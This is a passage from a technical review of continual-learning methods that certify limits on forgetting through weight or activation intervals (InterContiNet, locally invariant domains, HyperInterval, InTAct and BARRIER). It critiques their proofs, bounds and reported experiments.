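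A rough calculation shows that such numbers are possible. Suppose each unit has 1,000 inputs and every weight can lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If every input can be as large as $u$, the output can be as large as $1{,}000\times0.1\times u=100u$. AlexNet has eight layers of weights, and eight such layers would give limits $10^{16}$ times as large as the input.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reran InterContiNet on CIFAR-10 with settings that fit this explanation. They applied intervals only to a small classifier on top of fixed image features, so the bounds passed through far fewer layers, and they used radius learning rates of 1, 1 and 0.1.

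But loose bounds cannot fully explain the learning rates. On CIFAR-10, the original task-incremental run used the same network, starting radius and threshold as the class-incremental run, but a learning rate $10^{19}$ times as high. Removing the intervals from one output layer seems too small a change to account for that difference. The CIFAR-100 run also used AlexNet, with a starting radius five times as large and a learning rate of 100. If the slopes there were anywhere near $10^{20}$, a single step would have pushed $\sigma(\nu)$ to zero and closed the affected intervals.

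The separate heads could have hidden such a collapse, because a new head can learn from the shared layers' features even when those layers can no longer change. Wołczyk and colleagues take the continued learning on CIFAR-100 as further evidence that hard limits need not use up a network's ability to learn sooner than penalties do. But they plot the size of the box only for FashionMNIST, so the CIFAR-100 network may have been learning through its heads alone. A simple test would be to freeze the shared layers after the first task and train only new heads. If accuracy stayed at about 42%, the intervals were contributing little.

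## How can the largest safe region of weights be found?

InterContiNet stops at the first box that passes its accuracy test, although a much larger one might also pass. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for the largest box in which every network meets a stated requirement on the old task, then allow any training algorithm to work inside it.

### Safe updates and locally invariant domains

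The requirement uses a score $\phi(\theta,x,y)$ that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an example. In the experiments it is one minus the accuracy, so a correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. An update mechanism $\mathcal M$ is any procedure that takes the current weights and a new dataset $\mathcal D'$ and returns a change to the weights. The mechanism is $\delta$-safe if

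$$\mathbb E\big[\phi(\theta+\mathcal M(\theta,\mathcal D'),x,y)\big]\le\delta\quad\text{for every dataset }\mathcal D',$$

where the expectation runs over examples of the old task. If $\delta=0.1$, no new dataset can bring the accuracy on the old task below 90%. The definition sets no standard for the new task, because an adversary might choose $\mathcal D'$ and no method can promise to learn arbitrary data. The current weights must already meet the requirement, since $\mathcal D'$ might be empty.

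A locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected region $T$ that contains the current weights and in which every network has an expected score of at most $\delta$. Any mechanism that always ends inside $T$ is therefore $\delta$-safe. This argument requires only that every network in $T$ meets the limit on expected score, not that $T$ is connected. The current weights alone form an LID, but it is useless, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest LID by some measure of size, such as volume.

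A larger region helps in the following sense. If $T$ lies inside $T'$, every network in $T$ is also available in $T'$, so for any loss $\mathcal L$ on the new task,

$$\min_{\theta\in T'}\mathcal L(\theta,\mathcal D')\ \le\ \min_{\theta\in T}\mathcal L(\theta,\mathcal D').$$

This compares the best network in each region, but gradient descent may not find those networks. The comparison also applies only when one region contains the other. Otherwise, the region with more volume might still leave out the network needed for the next task.

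### Searching for a box

No practical algorithm can search through all connected regions, so the method considers only boxes. It also replaces the expectation with an average over $N$ examples, which requires the finite-sample correction discussed earlier. If $\alpha$ lists the lower and upper ends of all the intervals, the problem becomes

$$\max_\alpha\ |T(\alpha)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\theta'\in T(\alpha)}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(\theta',x_i,y_i)\le\delta.$$

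Interval bound propagation then replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound, $\hat\phi(\alpha)$. The framework also allows zonotopes, which have slanted sides and would fit a diagonal strip of good weights much better than a box. The paper gives a detailed method only for boxes.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same search for reinforcement-learning agents. It maximizes $\sum_i\log r_i$, one of several measures of the box's size, where $r_i$ is the radius of the interval for weight $i$. Apart from a constant, this sum is the logarithm of the box's volume. Its derivative with respect to $r_i$ is $1/r_i$, so widening a narrow interval increases the sum more than widening a wide one by the same amount.

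To handle the constraint, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a Lagrangian, which combines the size and the requirement in one formula:

$$L(\alpha,\lambda)=|T(\alpha)|+\lambda\big(\delta-\hat\phi(\alpha)\big),\qquad \max_\alpha\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\alpha,\lambda).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ penalizes boxes that break the requirement. If a box passes, the bracket is not negative, so $L$ is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where only the size remains. If a box fails, the bracket is negative, and $L$ falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. The maximum is therefore never at a box that fails.

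The algorithm alternates between two small steps. It should lower $L$ by changing $\lambda$ and raise $L$ by changing the box:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda-\eta_d\,(\delta-\hat\phi(\alpha))\big]_+,\qquad \alpha\leftarrow\alpha+\eta_p\,\nabla_\alpha L(\alpha,\lambda).$$

Here $\eta_d$ and $\eta_p$ are step sizes, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero. A further step keeps the trained weights inside the box.

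Suppose that all the weights in the two-input example network share one radius and that the true class must have a probability of at least 70% throughout the box, so $\delta=0.3$. At a radius of 0.1, the interval bound on this probability is 76%. This meets the requirement, so $\lambda$ falls and the radius can grow more easily. At a radius of 0.2, the bound is only 58%, so $\lambda$ rises until the penalty outweighs the gain in size and the radius shrinks. The penalty and the gain balance at a radius of about 0.134, where the bound is exactly 70%.

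Both updates have reversed signs in the preprint. As written, its rules would raise the Lagrange multiplier while the box is safe and lower it while the box is unsafe. They would also shrink the box when the multiplier is zero.

The printed signs probably come from the convention of *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), the optimization library that the project used, which minimizes an objective and maximizes over the multipliers. Under that convention, one minimizes $-|T(\alpha)|$ subject to $\hat\phi(\alpha)-\delta\le0$. The Lagrangian is then $-L$, and the printed signs are correct for it. The experiments probably ran correctly, since the reported boxes do grow during the search. Even an error here would not produce a false guarantee, because each finished box is checked separately.

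### A smooth substitute for accuracy

The search needs a smooth measure, so it uses soft accuracy (the average probability the network gives the true class) in place of accuracy. Soft accuracy can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a network sorts two examples into two classes and gives each example's true class a probability of 0.60. Both answers are right, and soft accuracy is 60%. If the probabilities change to 0.95 and 0.45, soft accuracy rises to 70%, but the second answer is now wrong.

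After the search, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore compute the certificate from true accuracy. The soft version still gives a lower bound on certified accuracy. The worst-case probability of the true class is at most 1 for an example that the intervals certify and at most 1/2 for one that they don't. If $s$ is the average worst-case probability, the certified accuracy is at least $2s-1$. A soft bound of 90% implies that the intervals certify at least 80% of the examples, but at 50% there is no guarantee that they certify any.

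Anisimov and colleagues choose the soft threshold so that meeting it guarantees the exact requirement. Their agents pick the action with the highest probability. If $M$ actions are safe in a state and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(M+1)$. The unsafe actions have a total probability below $1/(M+1)$, so the agent must pick a safe one.

They apply this test to the worst state rather than to an average, so high scores in other states can't make up for a low score in one. However, the test rejects some safe agents. An agent that gives its only safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions 0.1875 would act safely, but its total probability for safe actions is far below the threshold of 0.5.

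### Training inside the region

Once a safe box has been found, projection makes any update safe by replacing the updated weights with the nearest point in the box. This means clipping each weight to its interval. If an update moves a weight to 0.7 and the interval ends at 0.6, the weight becomes 0.6. Any other rule that returns weights inside the box would also preserve the guarantee.

Clipping after every step is better than clipping once at the end. Suppose the new task's loss is $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, both weights start at zero, and the box limits $w_1$ to at most 0.2 and $w_2$ to at most 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights equally and ends at $(0.5,0.5)$. Clipping that result gives $(0.2,0.5)$, with a loss of 0.09. With clipping after every step, $w_1$ stops at 0.2 while $w_2$ continues to 0.8, where the loss is zero.

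Clipping also avoids a weakness of InterContiNet, whose formula for the centres slows learning as the intervals narrow. With clipping, a step that stays inside the box is as long as in ordinary training.

For a sequence of tasks, the algorithm intersects each new box with the existing one. The boxes always overlap because both contain the current weights. The procedure has to stop only if the network failed to reach the required accuracy on the new task, because then no LID exists around its weights.

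Intersecting the old and new intervals can leave weights more room to move than InterContiNet's symmetric intervals do. In the earlier example, a new task pulls a weight to the upper end of $[0.4,0.6]$, and InterContiNet leaves its interval almost no radius. If the new search instead gives $[0.5,0.7]$, the intersection is $[0.5,0.6]$, and the weight can still move back for a later task.

However, the intersection removes half of that new interval, the values between 0.6 and 0.7, because they lie outside the old box. The search had already used some of the permitted error on those values. Searching only inside the old box would leave that error available for widening other intervals.

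### Why the largest box may not be the most useful

Suppose a model has output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its output on an old example with input $(1,0.1)$ may change by at most 0.2. The radii must satisfy $r_1+0.1\,r_2\le0.2$. The box with the largest area has $r_1=0.1$ and $r_2=1$, and its area is 0.4. If a new task requires the output on the input $(1,0)$ to change by 0.15, $r_1$ must be at least 0.15, so the largest box excludes every solution. A box with $r_1=0.15$ and $r_2=0.5$ contains one, although its area is only 0.3.

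The same thing happens with more weights. If a linear output has $p$ weights and may change by at most $t$, the box with the largest volume has

$$r_i=\frac{t}{p\,|x_i|}.$$

Every weight gets an equal share of the permitted change in output, so weights with little effect on the output get wide intervals and influential weights get narrow ones. If a weight's input is always zero on the old task, its interval can widen without limit and leave the old task's outputs unchanged, so the region's volume has no maximum.

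Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observed something similar in a real search. The box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the second task appeared early. The researchers suggest that the search mainly widens the intervals of weights that contribute little to the output and leaves almost no room for the decisive ones to change. It probably narrowed some intervals while widening others, because a later box that contained the earlier ones would still allow all their solutions.

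Depth adds to the problem because widening a weight's interval in an early layer also widens the intervals in every later layer. Early layers therefore tend to get narrow intervals. In a deep network, their weights may be almost fixed, leaving the last layers with nearly all the remaining freedom to change. For agents, Anisimov and colleagues also note that their theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can achieve the new goal.

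One remedy is to stop the search early and choose among the boxes it has saved. The algorithm can project the weights onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch. Since all the saved boxes contain the weights at which the search started, their union is also an LID. Training can switch between the boxes without breaking the guarantee, as long as all their certificates hold simultaneously.

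### Shaping the box for the next task

Another remedy is to change the objective. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose either freezing some weights or subtracting a penalty from the size of the box. To compute the penalty, they multiply the largest change the box allows each weight by that weight's importance, then sum over all weights. In their experiments on this, they use freezing and measure importance either by Fisher information, as in EWC, or by synaptic intelligence, which tracks each weight's contribution during training.

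If only the old task's data are available, the natural choice is to freeze the weights that matter most to that task. This assumes that the next task will need different weights, which may be false. A look-ahead buffer removes the need for this assumption by providing a few examples of the next task, so the algorithm can find the weights that matter to it and freeze the others. These examples affect only the choice of box, so the certificate for the old task remains valid even if they represent the next task poorly.

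The table gives the average accuracy over 15 runs on the second of two split-MNIST tasks, in the class-incremental setting with a look-ahead buffer. Without freezing, the accuracy was 0.20.

| Share of weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
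| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Freezing more than four fifths of the weights makes a network better at learning because a frozen weight has no radius and uses up none of the permitted error. If a linear output has 1,000 equally influential weights, the largest box gives each of them a thousandth of the permitted change. Freezing 825 leaves 175 to share it, so their intervals can be 5.7 times as wide. Freezing 95% is evidently too much, because it fixes weights that have to change for the second task.

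The results vary a lot between runs. At 82.5%, the standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.15, which implies a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05 for each average. The small differences between 80%, 82.5% and 85% may therefore be due to chance, but the improvement over 0.20 is too large to be explained by chance.

Without look-ahead data, the best result was 0.39, with only 5% of the weights frozen. Freezing half of them reduced it to 0.14, lower than with no freezing. This suggests that many of the weights that matter to one pair of digits also matter to another. Most of the benefit therefore depends on knowing something about the next task in advance. A developer planning a specific update might have this information, but a system that learns from an unpredictable stream would not.

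The network's state before the search also matters. In the class-incremental setting, a network assigns every input to its first two classes with high confidence, which makes new classes hard to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reduce this confidence by feeding the network random noise during training and penalizing it when it assigns the noise unequal class probabilities. The noise must differ enough from real examples not to interfere with the task.

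### Using stored examples

If the learner can keep some old examples, it doesn't have to remain in the original box. The buffer version of the algorithm first trains on the new task as usual. If accuracy is still below a target, it draws 200 stored examples from each earlier task, computes a new box around the current weights, and continues training inside it. In the class-incremental setting, it can repeat this up to seven times per task. The algorithm uses the stored examples only to compute the box, whereas ordinary replay trains on them.

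This lets the weights move much further, because each new box can extend beyond the last. But once they leave the original box, the certificate computed on the full training set no longer applies, and the new certificate covers only the stored examples used for the new box. Even if those 200 examples per task had played no part in the search, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 8.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

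### Results on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10

For split MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues paired odd and even digits at random in each of 100 runs. Their network had two convolutional layers with eight filters each, followed by one dense layer. They compared the method with plain gradient descent, EWC, learning without forgetting and InterContiNet.

In the task-incremental setting, all the continual-learning methods learned new tasks and kept the old ones. In the domain-incremental setting, the LID method had measured accuracy over all tasks close to that of the other methods and retained the first task better. It was also competitive in the class-incremental setting, where average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated.

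Only InterContiNet and the LID method provide certified accuracies. InterContiNet's certified accuracy was very close to its measured accuracy, which the paper interprets as a sign that its box had collapsed. A box that contains a single network has no gap between the two accuracies, but it also leaves no room to learn. A high guaranteed minimum is therefore useful only if the network can still learn the newest task.

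The comparison may be somewhat unfair to InterContiNet. The new split-MNIST experiments reuse the radius learning rates that Wołczyk and colleagues chose for a dense network in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. These rates may not suit a convolutional network, so poor tuning could explain part of the collapse. But a method that needs new learning rates for every network is harder to use, which is part of the authors' criticism.

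Stored examples helped most in the class-incremental setting, where the method with the largest buffer outperformed A-GEM. That buffer held 15,000 examples, a quarter of MNIST's training images. In the task-incremental setting, the method already did well without a buffer and gained little from one.

The main text and appendix give conflicting descriptions of the split CIFAR-10 experiment. In the main text, the tasks are five random pairs of classes, and a pre-trained ResNet-18 image network is trained in full on the first pair, then only in its last linear layer. The appendix lists four hand-picked pairs, such as cats and trucks, and describes a small multilayer classifier on top of the ResNet's features. In both versions, the features stay fixed while the network learns later tasks.

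In the domain-incremental setting, the method had consistently higher measured accuracy than the other methods over 15 runs. Its certified accuracy there was below the accuracy the unguaranteed methods actually achieved. This is normal for a worst-case limit, but it means the certificate alone would not show that the method is better. All methods did poorly in the class-incremental setting, although the LID method preserved the first task much better than the others.

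Fixed features make certification far easier than it was with AlexNet in 2022. If only a linear layer changes, each logit has its own weights and the inputs are fixed, so the interval test is exact for each individual example. The experiment therefore shows that useful limits are possible for a classifier on top of a fixed image network, but it does not test intervals across the ResNet's own layers.

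The timings on two split-MNIST tasks, cited earlier for InterContiNet, also cover the other methods. The figures are averages over 50 runs, in seconds.

| Method | Total time | Time spent finding the box |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 15.0 | none |
| EWC | 15.2 | none |
| Plain gradient descent | 16.1 | none |
| A-GEM | 20.3 | none |
| LID method | 43.2 | 12.9 |
| InterContiNet | 70.1 | 51.8 |

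The LID search took a quarter of the time that InterContiNet spent on its radii. It accounts for 13 of the 27 seconds that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method adds to plain gradient descent, although they attribute most of the extra time to it. The other 14 seconds probably went largely to projecting the weights after each step and choosing among the saved boxes. That work is repeated with every later update, whereas the search runs once per task.

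## What is guaranteed when intervals are moved to task embeddings or activations?

InterContiNet and the LID method put an interval on every weight and impose a hard constraint that keeps the weights inside their intervals during later training. This requires a great many intervals, and the output bounds loosen quickly with depth. Three other methods, from overlapping groups at the Jagiellonian University, put the intervals on smaller sets of values. HyperInterval puts them on a short list of numbers that represents a task, while InTAct and BARRIER put them on the values that enter selected layers.

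All three replace the hard constraint with a penalty in the training loss. This can still give a valid bound, with some change to the network being at most a known function of the penalty. But training trades the penalty off against the new objective, so the size of the limit is unknown until that training ends, whereas InterContiNet's limit is known as soon as training on the old task ends.

### HyperInterval: a box of task embeddings

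A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, the target network. For each task $t$, it takes an embedding $e_t$, a short list of trainable numbers, and produces the weights $H(e_t;\eta)$, where $\eta$ denotes the hypernetwork's own weights. *HyperInterval* (Krukowski, Ksiażek et al., 2024), called HINT in the 2025 journal version, replaces each embedding with a box of embeddings. In one split-MNIST experiment, the box has 24 dimensions, while the target network has about 475,000 weights.

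The intervals first pass through the hypernetwork, whose own weights are ordinary numbers, and give an interval for every target weight. Training images then pass through the target network with these interval weights. The training loss combines the ordinary loss at the midpoints of the logit intervals with the worst-case loss. At the end of a task, if the intervals certify an image, every embedding in the box produces a network that classifies it correctly. This guarantee may no longer hold after the next task, which changes $\eta$ and therefore the weights that every old embedding produces.

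If the system knows which task an image belongs to, it can use that task's embedding. If not, it can use a universal embedding, a single point that lies in every task's box. To make the boxes overlap, the method sets each coordinate of the box to

$$\Big[e_t-\frac{\gamma}{M},\ e_t+\frac{\gamma}{M}\Big],\qquad e_t=\frac{\gamma}{M}\cos(a_t),$$

where $M$ is the number of dimensions, $\gamma$ is a chosen size and $a_t$ is trainable. The universal embedding is the centre of the intersection. For split MNIST, $\gamma=15$ and $M=24$, so the radius is 0.625. If two tasks have centres of 0.4 and −0.3 in some coordinate, their intervals overlap from −0.225 to 0.325, and the universal value is 0.05.

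Krukowski and colleagues prove that the boxes of task embeddings, which they call nested, always intersect. Boxes of equal width can only overlap, not nest. A shorter proof that they intersect is that a cosine is always between -1 and 1, so every interval contains zero. The result guarantees little about forgetting, because the boxes overlap for any set of tasks, even contradictory ones, before training has begun. Weights that lie in two certified boxes solve both tasks, but an embedding shared by two boxes helps only if the hypernetwork turns it into weights that solve both.

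### The no-forgetting theorem assumes its conclusion

The theorem in *HyperInterval* applies to the final hypernetwork, after the last task. It assumes that for every old task, every example and every embedding in that task's box, the target network's output matches a label. The same must then hold throughout the intersection of the boxes, because the intersection lies inside every box. But any damage that later training did to the hypernetwork would already violate the assumption, so the theorem does not limit that damage.

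The printed assumption also has two problems. It must hold for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, which forces the outputs to equal a label exactly. It also only requires the outputs to match some label from the task, rather than the example's own label, so a network that is always wrong could satisfy it. A fixed tolerance and the correct label would fix both problems, but someone would still have to show that the final hypernetwork meets the condition.

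Training only encourages this. When the network learns task $T$, the loss includes a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{1}{3(T-1)}\sum_{t<T}\ \sum_{\mu\in\{\underline e_t,\,e_t,\,\overline e_t\}}\big\|H(\mu;\eta_{T-1})-H(\mu;\eta)\big\|^2 .$$

The penalty compares the old and new hypernetworks at three points in each old box: the centre and the two corners where every coordinate is at its lowest or every coordinate is at its highest. A box with 24 dimensions has about 16.8 million corners. Even if the penalty is zero, the hypernetwork's outputs can change elsewhere in the box. For example, in a two-dimensional box from −1 to 1, an update could add $c(\mu_1-\mu_2)$ to some target weight. This adds nothing at $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, but it adds $2c$ at $(1,-1)$. The universal embedding is usually not one of the three points for any task, so the penalty does not directly protect the one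 network that has to serve every task.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues exclude HINT from their experiments as "not strictly sound" because it places no hard constraints on updates to the hypernetwork's weights. They are right about the method as a whole, although the repaired theorem would be true as a conditional statement. The 2026 revision of the InTAct paper, which shares three authors with *HyperInterval*, does not address the objection and still lists HINT among the methods that provide formal assurances.

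Hard constraints on the hypernetwork would bring back the problem it was meant to solve. In the split-MNIST experiments, its last hidden layer has 75 units, so a dense output layer would need about 36 million weights, far more than the target network has. A less demanding remedy would be to store the intersection of the certified weight boxes and check, after the last task, whether the universal network's weights lie inside it. If they do, InterContiNet's argument applies without any old data. Otherwise, the user knows that the method offers no guarantee.

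### What HyperInterval achieved

An experiment with 100 tasks shows that the penalty allows forgetting. Each task used MNIST digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order, and the network received the task's identity. Later training lowered the accuracy on earlier tasks considerably, though never to the level of random guessing.

On split CIFAR-10 in the task-incremental setting, HyperInterval reached 92.41%, compared with InterContiNet's 72.64%. HyperInterval used a ResNet-18, a more modern network than InterContiNet's AlexNet, so the method may not account for all of the 20-point gain. The result also has no interval bound, because for convolutional networks Krukowski and colleagues pass intervals only through the hypernetwork. They run the target network normally and sort its outputs at the end.

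This presumably means running the network once with all the lower weights and once with all the upper ones, which does not bound the outputs for other weights in the intervals. For example, if an output is the product of two weights that both lie in $[-1,1]$, both runs give 1, but the weights $(1,-1)$ give −1.

When the task is unknown, the alternative to a universal embedding is to try every task's network and guess the task from how confident the outputs are. The table gives the average accuracy of both approaches, in per cent. The CIFAR-100 figures are the best obtained.

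| Dataset | Universal embedding | Guessing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 88.61 | 94.90 |
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 78.80 | 55.37 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 14.22 | 41.03 |

The split-MNIST result is much better than InterContiNet's 40.73%, and here the target network does use intervals throughout. On CIFAR-100, the network learned the first task but had difficulty with the rest, so one embedding was evidently not enough.

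The guessing method also uses intervals, but only as a heuristic. It weights an entropy score by the inverse width of each logit interval, because the right task is expected to give narrower intervals. As printed, however, the formula gives narrower intervals a higher score, and the method picks the task with the lowest score, so the weighting penalizes the tasks it was meant to favor. On both MNIST datasets, entropy without the weighting did about as well.

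### InTAct: a box around past activations

InTAct protects the function a layer computes rather than the values of its weights. Krukowski and colleagues designed it mainly for prompt-based learning, which freezes a large pretrained vision transformer (an image network built on attention) and trains only a shared classifier and a set of prompts, extra vectors fed into the transformer's layers.

After each task, InTAct records the 5th and 95th percentiles of every feature that enters a protected layer. These percentiles define a new box, and the method enlarges the stored box just enough to enclose it. The stored box therefore grows over time, while InterContiNet's box of weights shrinks.

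Suppose that training changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its biases by $\Delta b$. The output on features $z$ changes by $\Delta f(z)=\Delta W z+\Delta b$. For output $i$, the smallest and largest changes over the whole box are

$$\underline\delta_i=\Delta w_i^+\,\underline z-\Delta w_i^-\,\overline z+\Delta b_i,\qquad \overline\delta_i=\Delta w_i^+\,\overline z-\Delta w_i^-\,\underline z+\Delta b_i,$$

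where $\Delta w_i^+$ holds the increases in that output's weights and $\Delta w_i^-$ the sizes of the decreases. If two features lie in $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$, their weights change by 0.1 and −0.05, and the bias rises by 0.05, then the output changes by between −0.10 and 0.05. These limits are exact because each feature occurs only once in the formula. InTAct never passes the intervals on to another layer, so they have no chance to widen with depth.

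The penalty is $P=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i(\underline\delta_i^2+\overline\delta_i^2)$ for a layer with $N$ outputs. The theorem states that if $P\le\varepsilon$, no output changes by more than

$$\kappa=\sqrt{N\varepsilon/\lambda}$$

for any features inside the box. For features outside it, the limit rises by $\sqrt2\,\kappa\sum_j d_j/D_j$, where $D_j$ is the width of the box in dimension $j$ and $d_j$ is the distance beyond its edge.

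The proof is sound, but the limit is useful only if the final penalty is tiny. The experiments on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects in 200 classes, use $\lambda=0.001$. With these values, the limit guarantees that every logit stays within 0.1 of its old value only if the final penalty is at most $5\times10^{-8}$. A developer can get better limits by reading $\underline\delta_i$ and $\overline\delta_i$ after training, since these are exact for the finished layer. If they show that no logit moved by more than $\kappa$, any old example whose features stayed in place and whose true class led by more than $2\kappa$ is still classified correctly.

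This covers one update, because the penalty compares the current layer with the layer as it was after the previous task. Over ImageNet-R's 15 tasks, 14 updates of up to 0.1 each could move a logit for the first task by 1.4. InterContiNet's limit does not accumulate this way.

### Old features can move

The theorem holds the input to the layer fixed, but changing the prompts also changes the features of old images. The full change in a protected layer's output is

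$$\Delta f(z_{\text{new}})+W\,(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}}).$$

The theorem bounds the first term. A separate penalty discourages the second by keeping features close to those of the previous model. This penalty uses only the new task's images, so, as with Learning without Forgetting, the features of old images may change even if those of new images do not.

After the last task on ImageNet-R, between 96.1% and 97.0% of the old tasks' feature values lay inside their intervals. But an image has 768 features, so a typical old image lies outside the box in 23 to 30 of them. If the features were independent, the chance that all 768 fall between their 5th and 95th percentiles would be about $10^{-35}$. Real features are correlated, but Krukowski and colleagues note that a sample would rarely pass a test that required all its features to be inside their intervals. The bound for points outside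 the box is therefore the one that matters in practice.

That bound can be much tighter than the printed one. The proof shows that $\sum_j|\Delta w_{ij}|D_j\le\sqrt2\,\kappa$ for each output $i$, so the largest ratio $d_j/D_j$ can replace the sum of all the ratios. For an image that lies outside the interval in 25 dimensions, by a tenth of the interval's width in each, the limit falls from $4.5\kappa$ to $1.14\kappa$.

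Widening the box from the percentiles to the full range of recorded values would cover more images, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 74.23% to 71.37%.

### How much the interval penalty helps

InTAct's main experiments are domain-incremental, meaning each task introduces images of a new style or quality. Adding InTAct to KA-Prompt, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 71.30% to 71.89%. The gain was 1.39 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.05 on DomainNet, where it was within the variation between runs.

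Other prompt methods gained far more. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-R, in per cent.

| Prompt method | Alone | With InTAct |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 50.34 | 58.34 |
| DualPrompt | 53.31 | 61.85 |
| CODA-Prompt | 61.21 | 74.23 |
| KA-Prompt | 66.51 | 67.90 |

KA-Prompt already averages its classifier's weights over time, which may explain why it had less to gain. (Its runs also start from different pretrained weights, so only the comparison within each row is fair.)

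Removing the interval penalty from the CODA-Prompt version lowered accuracy by 3.48 points to 70.75%, a larger drop than from removing any other single term. That is still 9.5 points above CODA-Prompt alone, which means much of the improvement does not depend on the interval bound. The terms also interact, since removing both the interval penalty and the term that keeps each task's features compact lowered accuracy by 8.43 points, nearly twice the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

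Smaller values of $\lambda$ gave better accuracy on ImageNet-R, but they also weaken the penalty, which leaves the layer freer to change. Tuning for accuracy therefore tends to loosen the theorem's guarantee, much as it favoured low thresholds in InterContiNet.

Krukowski and colleagues also built HINT into CODA-Prompt, using a small hypernetwork that generates only the classifier. The combination scored 41.42% on ImageNet-R, about 20 points below CODA-Prompt alone, though they tried only eight settings.

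### BARRIER: protecting the rest while erasing a concept

Unlearning deliberately makes a network forget a concept, which can damage its other knowledge. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) uses InTAct's bound to limit that damage while a separate loss erases the concept.

The method collects the inputs to a layer for examples of the unwanted concept and finds the $k$ directions in which they vary most. Along each direction, the layer may change freely between the 5th and 95th percentiles of these inputs. A margin on each side extends to the edge of the range covered by the concept and the retained data together. The lower margins form one protected box, and the upper margins form another.

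Write $\Delta W_f$ for the weight change along these directions and $z$ for an activation's coordinates, measured from the concept's average. Interval arithmetic gives the smallest and largest change of each output over a protected box, in the vectors $\ell$ and $u$. For every point in that box,

$$\|\Delta W_f z\|^2\le\|\ell\|^2+\|u\|^2,$$

and the right-hand side is the penalty for that box.

The two boxes cover little of the space. An activation is in the lower box only if all $k$ coordinates fall in their lower margins, and in the upper box only if all fall in their upper margins. With two directions, the intervals and margins divide the plane into nine cells, and the boxes cover two opposite corners. With 32 directions, the number used in one experiment, they cover two cells out of about $1.9\times10^{15}$. Most retained activations will have some coordinates in the margins and others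 in the concept's own range.

A weaker bound holds everywhere. If $w_j$ is the width of the margins along direction $j$ and $P$ is the total penalty before weighting, then

$$\|\Delta W_f z\|\le\max_j\frac{|z_j|}{w_j}\,\sqrt{2P}.$$

Suppose the concept occupies $[-1,1]$ in one direction. If other data reach from −3 to 3, the margins are 2 wide and the factor at $z=3$ is 1.5. If they reach only from −1.1 to 1.1, the margins are 0.1 wide and the factor at $z=1.1$ is 11. The bound is therefore strongest where the concept is well separated from other data. The bound also applies inside the concept's own range, so a small penalty limits how much the method can erase.

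A separate penalty covers the remaining directions and weights each by how much the concept's examples vary along it. If the examples do not vary at all along some direction, that direction gets zero weight and the bound on the total change becomes infinite, even though retained data may use that direction.

Miksa and colleagues state that "nothing certifies a particular checkpoint". Computing $P$ for a finished layer gives a valid limit on its change, but the method does not require that limit to be small, and the theory does not show that the concept is gone.

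The largest experiments removed nudity from two image generators. Over 4,703 prompts, a detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 17 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and from 605 to 171 for Flux.1 [dev]. The Flux count was the lowest of the methods compared, but another method, GLoCE, reached 8 on Stable Diffusion. Image quality worsened, with FID, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images, rising from 14.10 to 16.61 for Stable Diffusion and from 21.32 to 31.11 for Flux.

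A smaller experiment tested the interval terms separately. It erased airplanes from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, with the strength of the protection tuned for each version.

| Version | Airplanes erased (%) | Other classes kept (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.20 | 98.62 | 12.02 |
| Without the interval terms | 99.00 | 99.40 | 17.76 |
| Intervals on all features, without the $k$ directions | 98.00 | 92.70 | 22.47 |

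The interval terms improved image quality, which is not the benefit one would expect from the theorem. The version without them erased more airplanes and preserved the other classes slightly better.

BARRIER comes closest to a guarantee for a whole model in an image-classification experiment. Miksa and colleagues removed a class from a vision transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet by changing only its last layer. Accuracy on the removed class fell to zero, while test accuracy on the other classes rose from 90.24% to 90.29%. Because every earlier layer was frozen, the features could not change, so a bound on the last layer's change also bounds the change in the logits. Comparing that bound with each retained example's margin would give a certified accuracy for the model, but only after training.

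## For which networks and tasks are the limits useful?

A limit on forgetting is useful only if the weight box is small enough to certify most of the old answers and large enough for the network to learn the new task. Both conditions become harder to meet with each layer the intervals pass through. The clearest successes therefore come from small networks and classifiers with one trainable layer on top of a frozen model.

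### Why depth is so costly

Under the centre-radius rule, a dense layer turns inputs with centre $m_h$ and radius $r_h$ into outputs with radius

$$r_z=|m_W|\,r_h+r_W\,|m_h|+r_W\,r_h+r_b.$$

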